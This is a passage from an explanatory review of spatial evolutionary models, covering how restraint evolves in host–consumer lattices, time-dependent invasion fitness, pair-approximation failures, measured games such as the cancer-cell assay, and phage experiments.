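He explained the two sides of the curve separately. At low τ, consumers are close to extinction, and patches of all sizes occur near that threshold. At high τ, the number of hosts hardly changes as τ rises, but the number of consumers falls, so fewer consumers are left to split large patches. His explanation makes the shape of the curve plausible but does not prove that evolution must stop at the curve's minimum. The match at two death rates suggests a general rule, but both cases used the same rate of host growth.

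The two measures disagree at low τ, where the connected patches are large but the correlation length is short. One likely reason is that hosts are so common there that most of them touch, so they can form large patches even if their positions are almost independent.

### Why pair equations predict shrinking patches

Pair equations don't represent patches, but Stacey tried to infer patch size from the chance that a host's neighbour is also a host. Only hosts at the edge of a patch have other kinds of neighbour, so a high chance implies large patches. The patch size he inferred fell as τ increased, although patches in the simulations became wider. For g = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the pair equations give a chance of about 0.48 at τ = 0.33 and about 0.44 at τ = 0.45. The equations capture how faster consumers thin out the hosts, but not how the remaining hosts gather into larger patches.

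Pair equations were more useful for predicting average densities, especially of hosts. Stacey combined those predictions with his argument about splitting patches to get reasonable estimates of the evolved τ for a range of death rates. He set one constant in this method from the curves for v = 0.2 and v = 0.4, so only the estimates at other death rates test the method.

### Locating the cost

Since no parameter represents the cost of fast spread, researchers have to measure it. Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, developed a method that shows at what distance selection turns against a trait. Overall selection on a trait is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The method divides it into two parts:

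overall selection = average selection within circles of radius r + selection among those circles.

The circles overlap and cover the whole area, so the method doesn't need distinct groups. With very small circles, the first part is zero because each circle holds at most one individual. With very large ones, it equals overall selection. Increasing r step by step shows how much each distance contributes. When Doekes and Hermsen applied this to a lattice model of a pathogen, selection within small areas favoured ever faster transmission, while selection at larger scales favoured restraint. A fixed cost c would reduce a fast strain's advantage over its immediate neighbours, but here the cost appears only in comparisons between areas.

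The cost also depends on the life cycle of the host. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, found that in models without recovery, local spread selects for restraint only if there are enough births and deaths among hosts (demographic turnover). When turnover is low, as in many human diseases, they expect restraint only if infection leads to long-lasting immunity. Immunity delays the return of susceptible hosts, as do slowly refilling empty sites in the host–consumer model. If individuals became susceptible again as soon as they recovered, a fast pathogen would use up few of the hosts its descendants need, and most of the emergent cost would disappear.

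## Why does early success fail to predict the winner?

On a lattice, a fast-spreading lineage of consumers can do better than its neighbours for many generations before it runs short of hosts, so an observer who measures success too early picks the wrong winner.

### One generation or many

Biologists often judge a new mutant by its invasion fitness, which is its initial growth rate when it is rare in an established population. The mutant can invade if this rate is positive but not if it is negative. The rate is positive when λ, the average number of surviving offspring that a mutant has in its lifetime, is above 1.

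In a well-mixed population, λ stays constant across generations while the mutant is rare, because its offspring meet the same average surroundings as their parent. After T generations, a founder has λ^T descendants on average. Suppose consumers with τ = 0.33 have reached equilibrium, so each leaves one offspring on average. A rare mutant with τ = 0.45 then has a λ of at least 0.45/0.33, which is about 1.36, and after ten generations it has more than 20 descendants on average. The mutant keeps its advantage as it becomes common because both strains draw on the same hosts, so figures from one generation are enough to identify the winner.

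On a lattice, later generations live on ground that earlier ones have depleted, so λ changes over time. The average number of descendants after T generations is the product λ₁λ₂…λ_T, and the first factor does not determine the rest. Suppose λ is 1.05 for the first 30 generations and 0.991 afterwards. A founder has 4.3 descendants on average in generation 30, but fewer than one after about generation 190.

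### Counting descendants over time

Rauch and colleagues measured this change in their 2002 study. With host growth g = 0.05 and consumer death v = 0.5, the average τ settled near 0.3. They then gave each new mutant a random τ between 0.2 and 1 to compare the whole range. New mutants with a higher τ had more offspring, but among all consumers, averaged over time, those with τ near 0.3 had the most, and those well above or below it had fewer than one each.

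Counting births explains how both results can be true. Suppose a strain has 500 members in total before it dies out, and none of them mutates further. Every member except the founder is the offspring of another member, so the 500 members have 499 offspring between them. They average 0.998 offspring each, however quickly the strain grew at first.

Rauch and colleagues defined a time-dependent invasion fitness, F(T, τ), as the expected number of descendants that a single mutant with transmissibility τ has after T generations. F(1, τ) is the usual average number of offspring, and the T-th root of F(T, τ) is the average growth factor per generation over T generations.

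Strains with τ below the stable value declined immediately. Strains with τ well above it went through three stages:

| Generations since the mutant arose | Fast strain's numbers | Compared with the stable type |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Growing | Ahead |
| About 30 to 200 | Shrinking | Still ahead |
| More than about 200 | Shrinking | Behind |

The reversal took longer for strains closer to the stable value. Rauch and colleagues found that the most successful values of τ were high over time spans of up to about 175 generations and near 0.3 over spans of more than about 250.

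The stable type is the one for which F stays above zero however large T becomes. Most lineages of the stable type still die out by chance. In a constant population of 5,000 identical consumers, one lineage eventually replaces the other 4,999, but the 5,000 founders still average one descendant each.

Strains that are bound to disappear can still be common at any given moment. When mutations are rare, the number of consumers of a given type is the rate at which such mutants arise multiplied by the area under their curve of F against T. That area is about 550 for the illustrative strain above and about 100 for a strain that shrinks by 1% per generation from the start. If both arise equally often, a snapshot of the population will contain over five times as many members of the first strain, though neither lasts.

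### Invasion trials

Continuing mutation complicates these measurements because new strains keep arising while researchers follow the old ones. Stacey and colleagues avoided this by introducing mutants with a fixed τ of 0.45 into a population with a fixed τ of 0.33, again with g = 0.1 and v = 0.2. They counted the surviving introduced lineages after each generation, and did the same for introduced consumers with the native τ.

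For about 74 generations, the fast lineages were more likely to survive. After that, they were less likely to survive, and none took over the population. Stacey and colleagues call the cause "descendant-shading" because the first generations deprive later ones of hosts, much as a tall tree deprives its seedlings of light.

The absence of takeovers is weak evidence that fast mutants are at a disadvantage, because with several thousand consumers, even a mutant identical to the natives would take over in only a handful of 10,000 trials. The crossing of the survival curves is better evidence.

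The reversal came much earlier here than in the 2002 study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the hosts here grew faster, the consumers lived longer, and the studies counted different things. The expected number of descendants is the chance that a lineage survives multiplied by the average size of the surviving lineages. Fast lineages that survive are probably larger, so fast lineages can still have more expected descendants than slow ones after their chance of survival has become lower.

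A jump from 0.33 to 0.45 would also take 24 upward mutations of 0.005 each in the evolving population. Stacey and colleagues found that the smaller the difference between mutant and native, the longer their survival curves overlapped. Small mutations can therefore accumulate almost unopposed, which explains why the evolving population contains a wide range of τ. A lineage that has accumulated many upward steps then exhausts its patch, as the introduced mutants did.

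### What the equations miss

Pair equations account for clustering, but the usual way to study an invasion with them is accurate only while the mutant is rare, so it can miss the decline. *Stochastic spatial models of plant diseases* explains that the method relies on a rare mutant's neighbourhoods settling into a typical composition while its share of the whole population is still close to zero. Modellers use that composition to correct the mutant's initial growth rate for local clustering and find out whether its numbers will grow.

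Running the pair equations for longer does not help, because they still favour the faster strain. *Invasion and extinction in the mean field approximation* (de Aguiar, Rauch and Bar-Yam, 2004) concludes that neither mean-field nor pair equations capture the key spatial behaviour of the model.

Stacey examined a different repair, proposed by Mercedes Pascual and colleagues for a model of plants and herbivores. It keeps the mean-field equations but raises the densities to powers chosen to fit lattice simulations. With one kind of herbivore, it can reproduce the changes in both populations. Stacey added a second kind that eats faster. If p is the density of plants and h and k are the densities of slow and fast herbivores, then

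dh/dt = c₁pᵃhᵇ − δh and dk/dt = c₂pᵃkᵇ − δk,

where c₂ is larger than c₁. Whenever h equals k, the two kinds die at the same rate but the fast one reproduces more. The slow kind can therefore never overtake the fast one. In the host–consumer model it can, since the average τ falls if it starts too high.

### The swapping test

A better formula for estimating triples from pairs might seem to be all that is missing. Stacey and colleagues devised a test that does not depend on the formula. At each time step of the lattice simulation, they did the following:

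1. They looked for consumers whose four neighbours were all hosts or empty sites.
2. They matched each native consumer with a mutant that had the same numbers of host and empty neighbours, such as three hosts and one empty site.
3. They exchanged the two.

They also exchanged isolated pairs of consumers in the same way. None of these exchanges changes the pair frequencies. In the example, the native belongs to three native–host pairs and one native–empty pair both before and after the exchange. The same is true of the mutant.

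Mutants with τ = 0.45 took over in 1,425 of 10,000 trials with swapping and in none without it. Stacey and colleagues also varied the fraction of possible exchanges they carried out, running 2,000 invasions at each fraction. The effect became detectable at about a quarter of the exchanges and levelled off at about nine tenths.

A swapped mutant gains nothing immediately, because its new neighbours are the same as its old ones. But its relatives had probably depleted the area around its old site, and its new site is more likely to have fresh hosts two or more steps away. The native that takes its place ends up in the depleted area. Swapping therefore shifts part of the harm caused by fast spread from the mutants' descendants to the natives'.

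Pair equations contain only the frequencies of single sites and pairs, so they give the same prediction with and without swapping. Mutants take over in one case and not in the other, so the equations must be wrong about at least one case. The same is true of every formula that estimates triples from pairs. This result also rules out any definition of fitness that depends only on a consumer's type and the average make-up of its immediate neighbourhood.

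The test does not rule out closures that track groups larger than pairs. If a host sits between two mutants and one mutant swaps places with a native, the pair frequencies stay the same, but a mutant–host–mutant triple becomes a native–host–mutant triple. Equations that track triples would capture this change. Testing them the same way would require matching consumers by their surroundings up to two steps away.

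Larger closures still have to cover an area about the size of a patch, which would be laborious even for small patches. A 3 × 3 block has 262,144 possible arrangements when each site can be in one of four states (empty, host, native or mutant). Symmetry reduces the number of variables, but not to a manageable set. This is a strong practical objection to larger closures, but it doesn't prove that no compact description exists.

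### Few neighbours or long distances?

Stacey and colleagues repeated the trials on a random regular graph, where each site also has four permanent neighbours. Mutants with τ = 0.45 took over in 2,233 of 10,000 trials without swapping. Swapping changed the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 1 point, so it had no detectable effect.

Having few neighbours is therefore not enough to stop fast consumers, because sites in a random regular graph are still close together. On a square lattice, a lineage can reach at most 221 sites within ten steps of its founder, including the founder's own. On a branching tree with four links per site, it could reach 118,097. A 250 × 250 lattice has only 62,500 sites, so in a random regular graph of that size, most sites are within ten steps of one another. Fast consumers can move on to distant hosts before they exhaust the ones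 nearby, and they harm many lineages besides their own.

The random regular graph still produces local correlations. In simulations of a well-mixed population, which rewired the links at every step, the chance that a consumer's neighbour was also a consumer closely followed the overall density of consumers (R² = 0.95). The relationship was weaker on the random regular graph (0.58) and weakest on the lattice (0.30). Pair equations can represent a correlation between neighbours, but not the separation between a depleted region and a flourishing one.

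Passing the swapping test does not guarantee that the pair equations are accurate on a random regular graph. They could still give the wrong density of consumers, just as they overestimated the share of infected individuals in the earlier disease model. The trials also covered only one pair of τ values, so they show that τ = 0.33 is not stable on this network, but not whether τ would rise to 1 or settle at another value above 0.33.

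The same distinction matters when individuals can change their contacts. In some epidemic models, a healthy individual can drop an infected neighbour and link to a healthy individual chosen at random from the whole population. Pair equations work for these models because random rewiring destroys correlations beyond pairs. Hosts in Stacey and colleagues' model can form new contacts only with neighbours, and they suggest studying epidemic models with similarly local rewiring.

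### Payoffs that depend on the length of measurement

These results make it hard to measure a game's payoffs in such a population. One natural method is to introduce a few individuals of one type into an established population of another, count their descendants, and enter the growth factor per generation in a payoff matrix. Stacey and colleagues note that the entries will depend on how long the count lasts.

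We can treat restrained consumers near the stable τ as cooperators and fast ones as defectors. After one generation, defectors among cooperators have a higher payoff than cooperators among cooperators, so the replicator equation would predict that defectors can invade. After 250 generations, with the same organisms and the same rules, the ranking is reversed, and the equation would predict that defectors cannot invade.

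With payoffs averaged over 250 generations, the replicator equation would predict the right winner, but it would still not be a good model. It assumes that a payoff advantage changes a strategy's share immediately, so it would predict that fast mutants decline from the start, when they actually grow for about 30 generations. It would also underestimate how many of them are present at any time.

### Does each type have a fitness?

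Stacey and colleagues conclude that assigning an invasion fitness to a strain is too drastic a simplification in this model. Each individual has a definite number of offspring, but members of the same strain fare differently at different times and places, so it is unclear which individuals to average over. *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* (Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues, 2008) goes further, arguing that assigning fitness to individual organisms does not work at all in spatial populations.

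Making fitness depend on how common a strain is would not solve the problem, because fast mutants are rare both when they first arrive and flourish and when they are about to disappear. The average density of hosts does not explain the difference either, because the boom and the collapse are local and hardly change the average.

The 2002 measurements suggest that a fitness value can still rank the strains if its timescale is specified. The number of offspring in one generation does not identify the stable type, but the fitness F measured over a timescale T does if T is long enough.

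Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020) reach a similar position by a more general argument in *Taming fitness*. They consider dark and light moths that survive better on bark of their own colour. Averaging a moth's success over dark and light forests is useful if the forests keep changing colour, but misleading if a factory darkens them permanently. If success is instead measured over a period long enough for every change to reverse, mutation turns dark lineages into light ones and back again, so both types have the same long-run growth rate. They conclude that no general fitness value can both explain and predict evolution, and recommend using invasion fitness only over a limited timescale.

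The host–consumer model appears to run long enough for depletion to have an effect, but not so long that mutation erases the founder's τ. Emptied patches grow back, and the effects of depletion show within 250 generations. Rauch and colleagues used a mutation rate of 15%, with each mutation changing τ by 0.005, so a lineage accumulates about 38 mutations in that time. If increases and decreases are equally likely, these mutations typically change τ by a total of only about 0.03. Over 10,000 generations, the typical change without selection would be about 0.19, and the founder's τ would matter much less.

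Other philosophers have tried to define a general value for fitness by letting the number of generations grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry describes one such definition, by Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey. They average the logarithms of the sizes of all possible lines of descent from an individual, weighting each by its probability, and calculate the growth rate over infinite time. The definition requires certain conditions, including that the population does not behave chaotically.

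This long-run value can rank organisms differently from F. For example, one organism might always have one offspring while another has none or two with equal probability, with their descendants following the same patterns. Both have one expected descendant after any number of generations, so F is the same for both. But the second organism's line is almost certain to die out eventually, so it is less fit by Pence and Ramsey's definition. Even the long-run ranking can therefore depend on whether fitness measures expected numbers or typical growth.

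Long-run measures also face an old objection, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If "fitter" means "leaves more descendants", saying that the fittest leave the most descendants explains nothing. F can show when a fast strain falls behind, but explaining why requires looking at the hosts its ancestors consumed.

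## Can emergent costs and benefits be written back as a game?

Researchers can summarise almost any population as a game by measuring how fast each type grows in different mixtures. This summary can be accurate without explaining where the payoffs come from, but it may fail when density, spatial arrangement or the experiment's length changes. Theorists have also tried to fit emergent costs into standard theory by letting payoffs change with the environment, or by treating restraint as help for relatives.

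### Games that researchers measure

*Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "game". A reductive game describes what individuals do to each other, and its payoffs belong to individuals, such as the number of offspring one cell leaves. An effective game describes how each type's growth depends on the make-up of the whole population, and its payoffs belong to types, such as the doubling time of a cell line. Kaznatcheev likens this to the difference between the kinetic energy of one molecule and the temperature of a gas.

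The game that individuals play can differ in kind from the game inferred from population totals. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators decline in a well-mixed population. On a large random regular graph with k = 4 neighbours per site, death–birth updating and weak selection, they spread at a rate proportional to b − kc = 1. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma in both cases, but an experimenter who saw only the population totals on the graph would infer a harmony game.

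An effective game therefore includes the effects of space without modeling space explicitly. The types in it don't have to interact directly, since two types that eat the same food affect each other's growth. This is the best argument for describing the host–consumer model as a game, because its consumers affect one another mainly through the hosts they share.

To measure such a game, let p be the share of type A, and let w_A and w_B be the growth rates of the two types. The replicator equation then implies

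d/dt ln[p/(1 − p)] = w_A − w_B.

If type A rises from 20% to 25% of the population in a day, the left-hand side is about 0.29, so A's growth advantage is 0.29 per day. Repeating the experiment with other starting mixtures shows how the advantage depends on p.

The interval between measurements has to be long enough for the change to exceed measurement error, but short enough that p stays nearly constant and the result describes one particular mixture. Errors have a larger effect when a type is rare. An error of one percentage point in each measurement makes the change in log-odds uncertain by about 0.06 when p is near 50%, but by about 0.7 when p is near 2%. The game is therefore hardest to measure at low frequencies, where measurements would show whether a new type can invade.

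### The cancer-cell game assay

Game models of cancer originally used payoffs that nobody had measured directly, as *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* explains. In 2019 Kaznatcheev and colleagues introduced a "game assay" to estimate these payoffs. They grew two lines of lung cancer cells together, one sensitive to the drug alectinib and one resistant, in eight starting mixtures that ranged from all sensitive to all resistant. They tested each mixture in four environments: with or without the drug, and with or without fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell found in tumours. They repeated each combination six times and measured the fluorescence of both cell lines every four hours for five days.

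The growth rates were used to estimate a payoff matrix for each environment. With fibroblasts and no drug, the matrix predicted that the two lines would coexist, as strategies do in a snowdrift game. In the other three environments, including the one without the drug, it predicted that resistant cells would take over. Adding the drug or removing the fibroblasts therefore changed the type of game as well as the size of the payoffs.

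Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026), in *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, fitted the same data with equations that also track population size. For sensitive cells S and resistant cells R without the drug, the first equation is

dS/dt = ρS[1 − (S + αR)/K],

where ρ is the growth rate of sensitive cells when they are few, K is the density they reach alone, and α is the effect of a resistant cell relative to that of another sensitive cell. The equation for resistant cells has the same form.

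The new model predicted the same winners in three environments, but it predicted that a few sensitive cells would persist without the drug or fibroblasts. In the new model, the resistant cells' advantage came from a higher maximum density, whereas the 2019 study had found that they grew faster. A payoff matrix cannot separate these two advantages because its four numbers combine the effects of growth and crowding.

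The evidence for the changed prediction is weak. Fibroblasts had no statistically significant effect on the competition coefficients, and Garjani and colleagues used the medians of widely scattered estimates to project the outcome beyond the five days of data. The comparison shows that the choice of equations can affect a long-run forecast, but not which forecast is right.

A game measured in a dish may also be a poor guide to treatment. Adaptive therapy adjusts the drug dose over time to delay the spread of resistance, partly by leaving drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with resistant ones. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* reports no benefit from adaptive therapy with alectinib in mice. Tumours in mice differ from cell cultures in many ways, so this result doesn't show that the 2019 measurements were wrong.

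### When a measured game stops working

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, identify when an equation for shares alone is enough. They start with the densities of two types, n₁ and n₂:

dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂) and dn₂/dt = n₂(r₂ + a₂₁n₁ + a₂₂n₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates without any interactions, and the a's form a payoff matrix. With N for the total density and f₁ and f₂ for the average payoffs, type 1's growth advantage is

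(r₁ − r₂) + N(f₁ − f₂).

If r₁ and r₂ are equal, density affects only the speed of change, and the replicator equation predicts the right winner. If they differ and the population is limited in size, the advantage can change sign with density.

Their example uses a₁₁ = −3, a₁₂ = −5, a₂₁ = 1 and a₂₂ = −4, which are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma with type 1 as the cooperator. With r₁ = r₂ = 1, defectors take over. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1, the types coexist, and cooperators make up 37.5% of the population. For these unequal values of r, the cooperators' growth advantage in an equal mixture is 1 − 2.5N, where N is the total density. An experimenter would measure an advantage of 0.75 for cooperators at a density of 0.1, but a disadvantage of 0.5 at a density of 0.6. Both measurements would be correct, but a game inferred from either one would not predict the outcome at the other density.

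Spatial arrangement causes a similar problem in the host–consumer model. An effective game assigns one growth advantage to each mixture of strains, but on a lattice the same mixture can have different advantages depending on where the strains live and which areas they have depleted. The invasion trials showed that the measured advantage also depends on how long the measurement lasts.

The experimental protocol can even remove the effect being studied. Kaznatcheev describes a design in which researchers grow cells on a plate, count them, and transfer a random sample to a fresh plate. Each transfer mixes the survivors and gives them new resources. If researchers treated the host–consumer model this way at short intervals, fast consumers would probably win every round, because their descendants would never have to live on sites their ancestors had emptied. The measured game would correctly predict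 the results of further transfers, but not the outcome on an undisturbed lattice.

### Payoffs that change with the environment

If payoffs depend on the state of the environment, a model can include that state as another variable. Joshua Weitz and colleagues (2016) did this in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. The environment has a quality n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (rich), and x is the share of cooperators:

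ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Cooperators improve the environment and defectors degrade it. θ is the ratio of the improvement rate to the degradation rate, and a small ε means strategies change faster than the environment. Each payoff is a weighted average of its values in the fully depleted (0) and fully rich (1) environments. For example, mutual cooperation earns (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁.

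Suppose that cooperation is the best choice when the environment is depleted and defection is the best choice when it is rich. Defectors then spread in a rich environment and degrade it until cooperators do better. Cooperators spread and restore the environment, and defectors gain the advantage again. The equations have a balance point at x = 1/(1 + θ), but it is unstable if

(R₀ − T₀)(P₁ − S₁) > (S₀ − P₀)(T₁ − R₁).

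The swings then grow until the population alternates between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors, staying longer near each extreme every time. If the inequality is reversed, the swings die away. Neither θ nor ε appears in the condition, so changing the speed of the feedback cannot stabilise the population.

Betz and colleagues gave each link in a network its own environment, either rich or depleted. At each step, with probability ω, a random player's links may change state. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with a random neighbour and may copy its strategy. The main simulations used these payoffs:

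| Link | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rich | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The names "rich" and "depleted" are slightly misleading. "Rich" means only that the link favours defection, and two cooperators earn more on a depleted link.

With these payoffs, the balance point in the 2016 equations is unstable, because 2 × 2 is greater than 1 × 1. In the model with separate links, faster environmental updating can stabilise it. One difference is that links of every kind keep switching in both directions, so the environment as a whole never becomes completely rich or depleted.

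A well-mixed population can also be bistable in the link model, although the model's feedback might seem to rule this out. With the switching probabilities in the main simulations, a settled link is rich 73% of the time between two cooperators, 44% between a cooperator and a defector, and 30% between two defectors. If links settle quickly, an established cooperator earns 3.55 per link on average, while a rare defector earns 3.44 because its behaviour makes its links less likely to be rich. Among established defectors, a rare cooperator earns 0.56 per link and a defector earns 0.60. Neither strategy can therefore invade the other.

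Sparse networks remove this bistability. With ω = 0.7, simulations on a complete graph of 1,000 players ended with all defectors if 20% or fewer of the players started as cooperators, and with all cooperators if 40% or more did. On a random regular graph with ten neighbours per site, cooperation increased from every starting share tested, even 1%. With four neighbours, cooperation moved towards an intermediate level. The pair equations reproduced both changes, while the mean-field equations gave the same bistable prediction for every network.

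The networks also damped oscillations. With ω = 0.05, the mean-field equations predicted lasting swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. On the complete graph, one strategy died out by chance within about one cycle. With four neighbours, on either a random graph or a square lattice, the simulations and the pair equations both settled at about 57% cooperators. With ten neighbours, the pair equations predicted lasting oscillations, but the simulated swings gradually faded. The pair equations were also less accurate for the square lattice than for the random graph with four neighbours, as expected given the lattice's short loops.

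Feedback games are useful even though their payoffs change. But the modeller still chooses both payoff matrices and the switching probabilities, and a link's switching probabilities depend only on its current state and the strategies of the two players it joins. In the host–consumer model, an empty site's chance of recovery depends on nearby hosts, and therefore on where earlier generations of consumers lived. Turning that process into a feedback game would require a map of the environment rather than a few average levels of quality.

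### Restraint as help for relatives

On a lattice, many of the neighbours that benefit from a slow consumer's restraint are its relatives, so the restraint resembles the altruism described by Hamilton's rule.

Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, expresses this conflict in a simple model. If x is an individual's competitiveness and y is the average in its group, its fitness is

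w = (x/y)(1 − y).

The factor x/y represents success within the group, and 1 − y represents the group's productivity, which falls as its members compete harder. Let r be the amount by which y rises when x rises by one unit. Competitiveness stops evolving when the direct gain from competing, (1 − y)/y, equals the loss from the resulting rise in y, r/y. At that point, competitiveness is 1 − r. If group members are unrelated, r is 0, so competitiveness rises to 1 and the group's productivity falls to zero. If r is 0.75, competitiveness settles at 0.25.

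In this model, r is also the fraction of the total variation in competitiveness that lies between groups. Frank therefore treats kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of the same calculation. Stacey cautions that theorists have formulated multilevel selection in several ways, not all of them equivalent, so the equivalence of kin and group selection in this model doesn't settle the wider debate.

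In *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism* (1998), Minus van Baalen and David Rand modelled individuals that move, die and reproduce into neighbouring empty sites. They used pair equations to calculate the typical neighbourhood of a rare altruist. Altruists can invade if the benefit of altruism, multiplied by the chance that an altruist's neighbour is also an altruist, exceeds the cost. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with that chance as the relatedness. Births, deaths and movement determine the relatedness, but the benefit and cost of each altruistic act remain parameters.

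In *Local densities connect spatial ecology to game, multilevel selection and inclusive fitness*, Tekwa, Gonzalez and Loreau make a similar connection more generally. They use local densities to derive relatedness, the structure coefficient of a spatial game, and a measure of selection between groups. A single set of spatial data can therefore supply the quantities for all three theories.

Lion and Boots used spatial equations to apply this reasoning to "prudent" parasites. They separated genetic structure (how related nearby parasites are) from demographic structure (how many susceptible hosts are nearby). Local spread affects both. Having relatives nearby does not guarantee that parasites will be prudent, which helps explain why the predictions depend on host turnover and immunity.

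In their 2008 review of spatial predator–prey models, Goodnight and colleagues argued that neither kin selection nor group selection describes how exploitation is limited, because the limit comes from patterns of organisms and resources that last for many generations. They proposed measuring both fitness over several generations and the "heritability" of the environment. In the host–consumer model, for example, offspring inherit their parent's transmissibility and are also born in areas that their ancestors have depleted or spared.

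The swapping test supports part of this objection. Swapping did not change how often neighbours belonged to the same strain, yet it allowed fast mutants to take over, so relatedness between neighbours is not enough to predict the winner. A mutant's early success is not enough to predict it either.

But these limits apply only to particular calculations. Hamilton's rule does not require the affected relatives to be neighbours, or even to be alive when the act takes place. In principle, a researcher could count every later birth that a consumer prevents by using up a host, and weight each one by relatedness. The result could explain restraint as avoiding harm to distant descendants and other kin. However, this first requires knowing which hosts would have survived and which consumers would have reached them, which usually requires running the simulation.

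It may therefore be easier to use kin selection to explain why restraint evolves than to predict the value of τ at which evolution settles. Frank accepts a similar limit on his equilibrium models. He uses them to identify opposing forces, and treats calculating how a population changes over time as a separate, complementary task.

### Higher costs, more cooperation

A cost can have unexpected effects on evolution even when the modeller sets it directly. *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) models individuals on a lattice where each site has eight neighbours. Each individual produces a public good at an inherited rate, and the good is shared equally among its own site and the eight neighbouring sites. The individual receives a benefit b for each unit it collects and incurs a cost c for each unit it produces.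 Neighbours with higher net payoffs are more likely to reproduce into an empty site, and small mutations change the production rate.

With b = 10, production rose to the maximum allowed when the cost c was 1.5 or less. When c was between 2 and 3, production fell to about the minimum that kept the population alive. Above 3, production increased again as c rose, and the population split into a majority of high producers and a minority that produced almost nothing.

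Based on the payoffs alone, cooperation should fail at c = 4.5. A producer gets back only about 1.1 from each unit it makes and needs at least four equally productive neighbours for a positive net payoff. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 2.2, far below the threshold of 8 that the rule b/c > k would require.

Cooperation survives because the population organises itself into travelling waves. Producers form the front of each wave and spread into empty ground. Selfish individuals invade them from behind and then die out locally for lack of public good, which leaves empty ground for other waves. Selection favours higher production at the front, where the most productive groups spread fastest, and lower production at the back.

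Raising the cost slows the producers' advance but speeds up the selfish individuals' invasion. Empty ground then appears faster, which gives producers more room to expand and strengthens selection for high production at the front. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the individuals, the waves disappeared, production fell and the population died out. The populations persist only if the lattice is much larger than the waves, so the simulations at high cost used lattices of about four million sites.

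The result assumes that population size can change and that nobody can reproduce without enough public good. Under these assumptions, knowing the exact cost of an act is not enough to predict whether a higher cost will reduce cooperation. However, producers still incur their cost immediately, unlike fast consumers.

### Starting from births and deaths

In *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* (2017), Michael Doebeli, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Burton Simon go further and argue that models should start with individuals that give birth and die at changing rates, because births and deaths produce evolution. Fitness would then be derived from the model, if it can be derived at all. They warn that in a complicated process, there may be no single number that predicts the long-term outcome.

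This approach suits the host–consumer model, where early growth does not show which strain will win. Games can still be useful, because a model of births and deaths can have many unknown rates, and a game may describe their combined effect with four measurable numbers. Tarnita and Traulsen's condition on growth rates shows when this simplification is exact for their two-type model.

Argasinski and Broom (2017) take a position between the two approaches in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*. They build a game from the rates at which interactions occur and the births and deaths that result from them. Births and deaths from other causes enter as background rates, which also affect the dynamics.

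Keeping births and deaths explicit also helps to predict timing. *Extinction rates in tumour public goods games* (Gerlee and Altrock, 2017) shows that standard replicator dynamics can miss differences in how long a tumour takes to reach equilibrium, because that time also depends on how quickly cells die and are replaced. Two tumours with the same payoff matrix could therefore reach the predicted mixture at very different times.

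### A scale from fixed to emergent payoffs

The table orders models by how much of a strategy's success the modeller specifies in advance, from the most fixed to the most emergent.

| What the modeller sets | What the dynamics determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, and how often each type meets its own kind | Each strategy's share and average payoff | Replicator equation for the donation game; Frank's model with a given relatedness |
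| Payoffs and a fixed network | Also who interacts with whom | Nowak and May's lattice game; the random-graph model of Ohtsuki and colleagues |
| Payoffs, with births and deaths that change density | Also crowding, group size or moving patterns | Stacey's volunteer's dilemma; the ecological public goods game; van Baalen and Rand's altruists; Colizzi and Hogeweg's waves |
| Payoffs for each environment, and rules for environmental change | Which payoffs apply at a given time or place | The feedback games of Weitz and colleagues and of Betz and colleagues |
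| Birth and death rates, with a direct cost for the trait | The benefit, and whether it outweighs the cost | The producers studied by Constable and colleagues; host–consumer models with an added trade-off |
| Rates of birth, death and spread, with no direct cost for the trait | Both the cost and the benefit | The basic host–consumer model |

The order of the middle rows is partly a matter of judgement. Colizzi and Hogeweg's model has a fixed cost per unit, but its spatial patterns affect evolution more than the changing environment does in a well-mixed feedback game.

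Researchers could measure an effective game in any of the populations in the table, so effective games don't belong to a single row. In the first row, the measured game is the one the modeller put in, but in the last row it also depends on where the consumers live, how many hosts remain and how long the measurement lasts.

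## Do living populations behave as the spatial models say?

Experiments with viruses, bacteria and yeast support several predictions of the spatial and ecological models. Viruses evolved restraint when they could spread only to nearby hosts, and yeast populations show linked changes in size and cooperation, which a model with constant population size cannot represent. In most experiments with people, a fixed network does not raise cooperation, probably because people don't copy successful neighbours the way the models assume.

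### Viruses that spread only locally

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether local spread favours restraint, using the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a bacterial virus (phage) that kills it. They divided the organisms among a large array of wells, each holding a small population, and moved samples between wells. In some arrays migrants went only to nearby wells, and in others they could go to any well. The population in a single well was likely to die out, but migrants could recolonise the well, so bacteria and phages could persist in the array as a whole.

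"Rapacious" phages displaced "prudent" ones when the two competed for the same bacteria, but prudent phages were more productive on their own. Prudent phages dominated when migration was local, and rapacious phages evolved when it was unrestricted. Stacey and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations, where fast consumers took over on a random regular graph but not on a square lattice.

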